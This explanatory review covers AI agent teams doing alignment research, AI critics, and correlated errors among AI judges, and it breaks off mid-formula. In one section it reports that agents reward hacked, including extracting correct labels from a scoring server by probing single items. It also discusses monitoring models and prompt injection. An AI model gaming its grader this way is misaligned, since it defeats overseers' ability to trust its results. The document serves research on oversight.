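The best-known study of such a team, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), gave agents an open problem in scalable oversight: how to train a system on people's ratings without teaching it their mistakes. The study used a weak model (the teacher) in place of the people and a stronger model (the student) in place of the system. The teacher judged which of two chat replies was better, and the agents had to find a way to train the student that made the most of these unreliable labels.

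The measure of success was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the faulty labels cost it nothing. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

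Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They could post findings to a forum, exchange code through a common store, and send predictions to a separate server that returned the PGR. The correct labels stayed outside the sandboxes. Nobody prescribed a workflow, because in early trials a fixed sequence of steps had made the agents less effective. The agents in those trials did best when every finding was copied into each sandbox for them to browse. When they had to search a remote database instead, they mostly entered keywords, which turned up only what they already knew to look for.

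Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Many of their methods were simple. One, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched patterns inside the student model.

These figures show that agents can make rapid progress on a problem with a clear score. They are less useful for comparing agents with people, because the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test set to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may reflect a good fit to that particular test.

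### Where the gains stopped

The gains carried over unevenly to other data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied on the untrained student's own guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

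Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspected the gain was small because the trial used only one simple way of reading the model's preferences, but they had no better result to report.

The agents also reward hacked, meaning they earned high scores by exploiting flaws in how their work was graded. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the code data, agents ran the programs against tests to see which worked. Agents also trained the same model many times with different random starting values and kept the version that happened to score highest.

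In the most elaborate trick, an agent extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing its prediction for a single test item and checking whether the score went up. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks, and when they fixed one flaw, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. The team disqualified the entries it caught, but agents can spread an undetected trick through a shared forum as easily as an honest method.

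### The follow-up study

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a similar system with tighter controls. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, caving to a user's mistaken beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. Each team had a forum, a leaderboard and a shared survey of earlier research.

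Before testing a method, an agent had to write a short paper describing it and the reasons for trying it. The system then locked the text and posted it unchanged with the result, so the agent could not adjust its explanation afterwards. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the paper matched the code. For each benchmark, the score was

closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

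This resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if the score on any one of them does not improve.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for caving to users) to 96% (for reward hacking). All ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted ideas for seven behaviours, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each agent result was typically the best of 150 or more attempts. Comparing averages can also mislead. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but Anthropic put the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

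The study also tested a team without the forum and leaderboard. On the problem of caving to users, that team closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for the full system. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be chance. A team with a ready-made survey but no internet access closed 29.4%, more than the full system. The comparison by Qu and colleagues is therefore better evidence that sharing helps.

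In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a much stronger result at production scale than the 0.5 points in the first study, but it covers only the ten behaviours the automated audit measured.

### Why teams settle on the same ideas

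Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of team. In one, each of the nine agents received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as examining the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. In the other, the agents received no direction. The directed team improved faster and finished higher, though the undirected team still reached almost three times the human baseline.

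To measure the variety of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy across the agents at each step:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents choose the same family, H is 0. If eight choose one family and the ninth another, it is 0.50 bits, and if all nine choose different families it is 3.17. In the undirected team, entropy fell quickly as the agents crowded into a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Different starting directions largely prevented this.

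Both teams had the forum, so the forum alone can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is that copies of one model with the same instructions tend to think of the same ideas first. When Claude wrote a large list of specific ideas before the research started, the list also leaned heavily towards self-training.

Sharing can narrow the search further, because all the agents can see which method is ahead. In the run by Zhang and colleagues, another account followed up on 194 of the 232 new best results within six hours, and most side branches soon ended. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that teams generating ideas converged too early mainly because of how the agents were connected, and that larger groups and denser connections made this worse.

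Zhang and colleagues tracked the problem with an effective number of clusters, e^H, this time with H in natural logarithms. Four equally popular ideas give a value of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the posts and the others for 1% each, the value is only about 1.2. After five days, a single cluster accounted for more than a third of all activity and progress had stalled. The researchers showed the agents neglected ideas and told eight of them to favour these when one cluster grew too large. Within three hours of the restart, an agent set a new best score by editing a part of the network that the leading methods had left unused. The gain was small, and the diagnosis depended on how similar two posts had to be to count as one idea. Under the software's default setting, the largest cluster would have accounted for only about 8% of activity.

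The follow-up study found no benefit from more varied starting points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five agents either five different human ideas, one common idea, or none. Five different ideas produced more variety at first (1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for a common idea), but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. All the teams ended near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, and those without human ideas finished slightly ahead. The results may conflict with the earlier study's because the human ideas were detailed proposals, while the earlier directions were vague and left the agents more freedom. Convergence also does little harm if the team has settled on the best family of methods. The two studies used different models and problems, so neither explanation is certain.

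### What people still did

People did most of their work before and after the agents' search. In the first Anthropic study, they chose a problem that a program could score, picked the two models and built the datasets. They removed patterns that might give answers away, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty. During the research, they could follow the agents on a dashboard. They also looked for cheating and tested the methods on new data, which revealed the methods' limits. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in this kind of research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

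The follow-up study shows how much the results depend on the evaluation. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team was scored on a single benchmark and found a method that closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks the team had not seen, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. In a similar test on disguised harmful requests, many of the highest-scoring methods also made the model refuse harmless requests, which only a separate check on refusals revealed.

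People also need to be able to follow what the agents did. The follow-up produced 1,601 methods, far more than anyone could rerun, which was one reason each had to come with a paper. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that people struggle to verify, and they suggest training agents to write methods that are easier to understand.

Much safety research has no score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents doing such work could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if none intended sabotage. Developers might then release a dangerous system because the research appeared to show that it was safe.

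## How one agent criticises another, and whether it helps

To catch work that is convincing but wrong, a second agent can look for faults before anyone relies on it. In the simplest arrangement, the critic receives a question and a finished answer, and returns comments attached to quotations from the answer. OpenAI's CriticGPT worked this way. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted that line and objected that users could get around it by giving another folder a similar name. For instance, a folder called "/safedir2" would pass the check.

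### From the critic's first look to the solver's reply

A critic that sees only a final answer has to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is right. If it also sees the steps, it can test them one by one and name the first that fails. With tools, it can check claims against evidence outside the text. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, compared OpenAI reviewers that saw only a proposed change to a program with reviewers that could read the whole project and run its code. The reviewers with more access caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

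Finding a fault usually means redoing part of the work. In 95% to 100% of the reviews that reached a correct verdict, the critics studied by Elasky and colleagues had worked the matter out themselves. Such a review can help even if the critic and solver are the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the critic can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim and look up evidence that the solver never sought.

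Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested a critic that checks the facts before it judges. It reviews an agent that is partway through a job in simulated phone and web apps:

1. A program makes a copy of the apps as they stand at that point in the job.
2. The critic inspects the copy with the agent's tools. Its instructions allow it to read but not to change anything.
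3. It compares the task's requirements and the agent's claims with what the apps contain, and gives a verdict.
4. If it finds a fault, it sends the agent a critique and a corrected next action. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The agent reads the message and carries on with the job.

A short critique can work better than a detailed one. Imbue (2026), a software company, describes a case in which a model received a detailed critique of some code, devised its own fix and got it wrong. When the model received only a short summary of the same critique, it fixed everything.

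The solver may also ignore the critic. If it changes its answer, it may fix the error, replace it with another error, or change a correct answer to a wrong one.

### When criticism raises accuracy

A critic's recall, d, is the share of wrong answers that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right answers that it flags. Uptake, u, is the share of flagged answers that the solver then changes. Changing a wrong answer repairs it with probability r, and changing a right one spoils it with probability h. If a share p of the answers are right before the critique, the share afterwards is

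p' = p(1 − f·u·h) + (1 − p)·d·u·r.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p = 0.7, f = 0.1, d = 0.6, u = 0.5, h = 0.8 and r = 0.5. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The critic flags 70 of the right answers and 180 of the wrong ones. The solver changes half of the flagged answers in each group, which spoils 28 right answers and repairs 45 wrong ones. This leaves 717 right answers, so p' = 0.717.

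Of this critic's 250 flags, 180 point to a real error, a precision of 72%, yet the gain in accuracy is only 1.7 points. If the solver acted on every flag, the gain would double to 3.4 points. But higher uptake cannot make a harmful critic useful, because it increases spoiled and repaired answers in the same proportion. The formula matches Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's for peer exchange, with a equal to d·u·r and b equal to f·u·h, so it has the same kind of threshold. With these rates, criticism lowers accuracy if the solver's initial accuracy is above 79%.

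Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested an equivalent equation on measured rates. Language models stated the chemical formulas of various compounds and got 22% wrong. A program checked the formulas against a database, flagged 82% of the errors and gave the model the correct entry for each. The model then corrected 97% of the flagged errors. If false alarms do no harm, these rates predict that 4.5% of the formulas will still be wrong, compared with the 4% observed.

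The version with a single u assumes that solvers respond the same way to justified and mistaken flags, but a good solver should accept justified flags and resist mistaken ones.

### Correct criticism that changes nothing

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured these rates on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b played every part in four arrangements:

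- One agent answered once.
- One agent had up to three attempts, with a hint after each failure.
- A planner broke the problem down, an executor wrote an answer, and a reviewer either approved it or sent it back with criticism.
- Three peers discussed the problem, criticised a shared candidate answer and submitted it only when all three approved.

The last two arrangements also allowed up to three submissions. A separate evaluator, again gpt-oss-120b, compared answers with the known solutions, so the researchers could tell which flags were justified. A single agent solved 56.8% of the problems with one attempt and 78.8% with three. The table compares the two team designs:

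| Measure | Pipeline with reviewer | Three peers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Flags that pointed to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers flagged (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Answers changed after a justified flag (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Answers changed after a mistaken flag | 19.9% | 64.8% |
| Wrong answers repaired after a justified flag | 5.1% | 28.6% |
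| Right answers still right after a mistaken flag | 92.1% | 70.8% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often when it objected, but two thirds of its justified objections left the answer unchanged. The executor received the reviewer's criticism in a separate field of the prompt and could disregard it, which also protected the pipeline from bad criticism. The peers all worked on one candidate, which an objection could replace directly. How often criticism changed the answer therefore depended on each system's rules as well as on how persuasive the criticism was.

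In one problem, the pipeline had to find the largest starting value for which a sequence stays bounded. The executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the system submitted 1 anyway. The correct answer was 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger than the reviewer's value. If the system had accepted the reviewer's correction, it would have counted as uptake, but the answer would still have been wrong.

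Much of the peers' lead came from the discussion that produced the candidate, so uptake does not explain all of it. Internal review raised accuracy by nearly the same amount in both systems, 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 points among the peers, because the peers repaired a larger share of their wrong candidates but had fewer of them. The peers also wrote about 616,000 tokens per problem, compared with 400,000 for the pipeline and 48,000 for the single agent with three attempts.

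Yang and colleagues then tested two changes to how the executor received criticism. When they required the executor to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's point, uptake fell to 20% or less and the pipeline solved only 82.5% of the problems. The executor could follow this rule by adding a sentence without changing its answer. When they placed the criticism in the executor's main working text, the pipeline solved 86.3%. Yet measured uptake was at most 25%, below that of the original pipeline, so accuracy and uptake did not rise together.

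A smaller trial with Google's Gemma 3 reversed the ranking. On 835 problems, the pipeline solved 65.6%, a single agent with retries 60.5%, and the peers 58.7%. The peers again acted on justified criticism far more often than the pipeline did, at 74.2% compared with 9.2%. Measuring this rate shows where a system loses useful corrections, but it does not predict which system will solve more problems.

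### Interrupting work that is going well

On longer jobs, a critic must also choose when to comment. Li and colleagues studied this by replaying 1,864 runs of agents that used apps, shopped online or did household tasks in a text-based world. At every step except the last, they inserted a message and let the agent finish the job, which gave about 82,000 alternative endings. The message came from the critic described above, the agent's own reflection, a stronger model, or an adviser with notes on past failures.

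In the app tasks, a message at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score whichever source it came from, including a critic that had checked the live apps. The largest drops were 0.14 for a Gemma agent and 0.32 for a Qwen agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this may come from the rerun itself, since an agent can take a different path even without advice.

The position of the first error was also a poor guide to when to intervene. In the Gemma runs that advice could rescue, the first error was usually in the last third of the run, but advice helped most in the middle. A critic that waits for a clear mistake may therefore intervene too late.

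The team's best system learned from the alternative endings when to step in, and limited how many successful runs it interrupted. With the adviser that had notes on past failures, it raised scores by an average of 7.8 points across 12 settings. Versions that used the critic instead did less well.

### Self-critique and peer critique

The cheapest critic is the solver itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine kinds of task. Their checkers accepted or rejected each answer, and a rejected answer led to a fresh attempt instead of a revision. They measured the benefit as

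gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy.

The critic in the earlier illustration would accept 630 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted answers would be right. This is a gain of 14 points, compared with 1.7 from revision. The gain is an upper limit because it assumes unlimited attempts and the same 70% chance of success on every question. But the example shows that a critic can be useful for discarding answers even when the solver is bad at repairing them. In a related design, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a sceptical checker decides whether the system answers at all.

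Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when another model in the same family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models have less to gain from rechecking their answers because they already check their work while solving problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

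In *ReThinker* (2026), a critic stage inside a single system raised the average number of right answers from 2.1 to 2.6 out of five per problem. The advantage of using a different model as critic was less clear in a test with newer models. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a review by Claude in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the work. One review from each model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the improvement may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify some of the records of Claude's reviews.

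Self-critique works worst when the model lacks the fact it needs. Polat and colleagues asked models to reconsider their figures for the energy involved in forming a compound, without using tools. The models corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 right ones to wrong ones.

### Tests, databases and proof checkers

A critic that reads an argument can be misled by it. A software test passes or fails regardless of what the programmer writes about the code, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The database check by Polat and colleagues can't be misled by an argument either, and it also supplies the correct value. Given that value, models repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged errors. When a different detector flagged formation energies only because the model's repeated answers disagreed, 46% of the reworked answers were correct.

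These checks can still be wrong if people choose the wrong standard. In one trial, the database check flagged 116 answers about the band gap, a property of materials, as errors, but 107 of them were right. The models had given experimental values, while the database held results from a type of calculation that gives lower values. A solver that deferred to the check would have replaced correct answers with incorrect ones. The check can also miss claims it doesn't recognise in the text. With one Qwen model, it caught none of 57 wrong formation energies.

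Software tests have a similar weakness, since somebody has to choose the cases. Elasky and colleagues found that when judges wrongly accepted a program, they had run only the test cases put forward by the solver or critic 35% to 70% of the time, depending on the models. A proof checker avoids this problem for the proof itself, but a person must still make sure that the formal statement matches the original question.

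### People working with AI critics

CriticGPT was an early attempt to help people judge answers they could not reliably assess alone. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and rate critiques of it, then used the ratings to train the critic by reinforcement learning. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each example.

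CriticGPT also invented bugs, and settings that made it catch more real bugs also produced more false ones. The team therefore let contractors edit critiques that CriticGPT had drafted. The edited critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques by people working alone, and contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's, however. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any.

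In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it found one, in 24% of cases a second person who read the critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers. The code in the main tests was short, and the researchers did not test whether better critiques led to better-trained models.

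By late 2025, OpenAI was using a much more capable reviewer on everyday software projects. Trębacz and colleagues made precision the priority, because programmers stop reading a tool that wastes their time. They wanted each comment to be worth more than it costs:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only fifteen minutes, the chance has to exceed about 86%.

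In real work, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% for code written by people. These rates don't measure how many of the edits were improvements. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI peer reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, so the results measure recall but not precision.

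The AAAI-26 conference tried AI reviews alongside human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also judged the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, and 49.4% said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught.

People who rely on the same AI critique may also come to judge more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial used only one paper and the two groups were different people, so the narrower spread could be chance. If the effect is real, several people who approve an AI critique are a weaker check than the same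 number of people judging independently.

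## How independent the checkers are

A panel of AI models can be a weaker check than its size suggests, even if each model reviews the work separately, because models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. The more often this happens, the less their agreement counts as evidence that the work is correct.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The hope that several checkers will do better than one goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and each member has the same probability, above one half, of being right, regardless of whether the others are right. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares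 the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

If three independent voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 70%, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, but only 70% if the three always make the same mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes a case close to this extreme, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on shares and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy.

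Voters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar makes all of them more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and List say in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is arguably the situation in every courtroom and in many expert panels. Adding jurors can help a group interpret its evidence correctly but can't correct for misleading evidence.

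Suppose each checker is right 80% of the time on most questions, but only 30% on the one question in five that is misleading. Each checker is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right on 76% of questions and a majority of nine on 80%. A panel of thousands would still be right on only 80%, because it would get almost every misleading question wrong. Nine independent checkers with the same average accuracy would reach 90%.

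### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss with a formula from survey statistics. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters who would carry as much information as a panel of correlated ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. To find φ for a pair, one writes a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, and correlates the two lists. If φ is 0, all k votes count in full, and if φ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote.

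The formula comes from comparing variances. If one vote has variance σ², the average of k votes has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two equal.

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives

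9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

As the number of judges, k, grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so a panel with this level of correlation can never be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. A panel of five is already worth 1.96.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Kohli then simulated a panel in which each judge kept its own error rates for easy, medium and hard pairs but voted independently. The simulated panel was right on about 94% of the pairs. The simulation already accounted for some pairs being harder for every judge, so this shared difficulty explains little of the 22-point gap.

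All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on, instead of 9.1%. Agreement was still informative, because the panel's accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one judge dissented.

Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about sentence pairs like these. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two replies, it was worth 1.99. The panel was right 92.7% of the time on that task, while the best judge was right 95.5% of the time. But a designer can't simply use the best judge, because finding it requires a set of known correct answers.

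Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel's accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising φ to 0.456 and lowering accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating each judge's error pattern, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors often coincided with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

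A much larger panel did no better on this measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three families of sentence tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They added that the count depends on what the panel is for. Scoring answers only as right or wrong treats two different wrong labels as the same mistake. When the aim was to reproduce the split in people's opinions, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels.

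A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. However, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries that took the median of their members' scores did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven panels.

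### Why models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually both right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore corrected for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

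On questions with two answers, two models that are each 90% accurate and agree 91% of the time would score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, where 0.82 is how often they would agree if they were independent. Independent models score 0. On questions with more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues divided the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. The researchers' conclusions about the cause are preliminary. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not account for the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different internal architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. A plausible cause is that developers train on much of the same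 text with similar methods, but this is hard to test without a way to make a model less similar and equally capable.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave 198 graduate-level science questions to four models from different developers and examined the six on which all four gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two of those answers were right but in an unexpected format. In the other four cases, the models had followed the same convention or assumption. For example, all four gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, while the answer key listed it per gram. On a question about a particle accelerator, they all set up the count of revolutions in the same way and answered 2,500 instead of 3,536.

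Models also tend to give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key, and the marks correlated with similarity of mistakes at 0.84 on average. Some of this reflects real ability, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version with an answer key (51% to 41%). Barring models from judging their own work is therefore not enough to remove this bias.

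### What mixing model families achieves

An obvious remedy is to choose checkers from different developers. Lu and colleagues had found that models gained most from a checker outside their own family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the remedy on false agreement, in which two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

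false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent checkers would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower ρ to 0.26 and the share they both accept to 8.2%. If the replacement instead accepts 25% of false claims, that share goes back up to 9.5%.

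Gorbett and colleagues measured a similarly small gain in 15 open models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, mixed pairs had slightly more false agreement than same-family pairs, 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is more informative than knowing who built the models.

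Kohli's results support the same conclusion. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* reported a larger difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Adding a new prompt to its panel contributed little compared with adding a new model family.

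Designers can do better if they choose judges by the errors they make. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two. The best swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. These swaps replaced judges ranked in the top six with judges ranked 15th or lower, because the strong judges had been repeating each other's judgments. This search needs a set of items with known answers.

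Giving checkers different inputs can also make their errors less alike, even when they all use the same model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) built three classifiers on one model to identify who was speaking at city council meetings, and gave each a different selection of material. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones neither of the others made. The classifiers were 84.7% to 86.7% accurate individually and 87.7% accurate by majority vote.

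Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without known answers. A program gives both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both checkers accept both claims, they must have made an error together. The test misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that pattern looks the same as a correct answer. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models accepted in their text answers were false, but the test could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

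### When agreement is good evidence

Liu's main experiment produced a much more favourable result for panels. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the experiment compared ways of choosing among them. The simplest was to take the most common answer. Another was to use a process reward model, a checker trained to score each step of a solution. In the third, four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and a program chose the solution whose answer matched most of theirs. The table gives the percentage of problems each method got right:

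| Test | Most common of 12 | Better of two step-checkers | Agreement across models | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed competition mathematics | 95.2 | 94.6 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| US mathematics contest, 2024 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| US mathematics contest, 2025 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Graduate science | 33.3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

Agreement across a panel of models beat the step-checkers on all four tests and needed no training. But each contest had only 30 problems, and the panel's lead over the better step-checker in science was small enough to be due to chance. Another trained checker, which scored whole solutions instead of steps, matched the panel on the 2024 contest.

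The average error correlation across families in Liu's panel was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's, so less correlated errors can't explain why Liu's panel did so well. At that correlation, its four models are worth only about 1.7 independent votes. But the formula uses only whether each model was wrong, and a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers match. On a mathematics problem, models that fail often arrive at different numbers. If two models correctly answer 42 and the others answer 17 and 60, 42 wins. On a yes-or-no question, the vote would be tied because the two wrong models would have to give the same answer.

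Liu expressed this as the rate at which a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer. In the simplest version, it is

P(all M models are wrong) × sᴹ,

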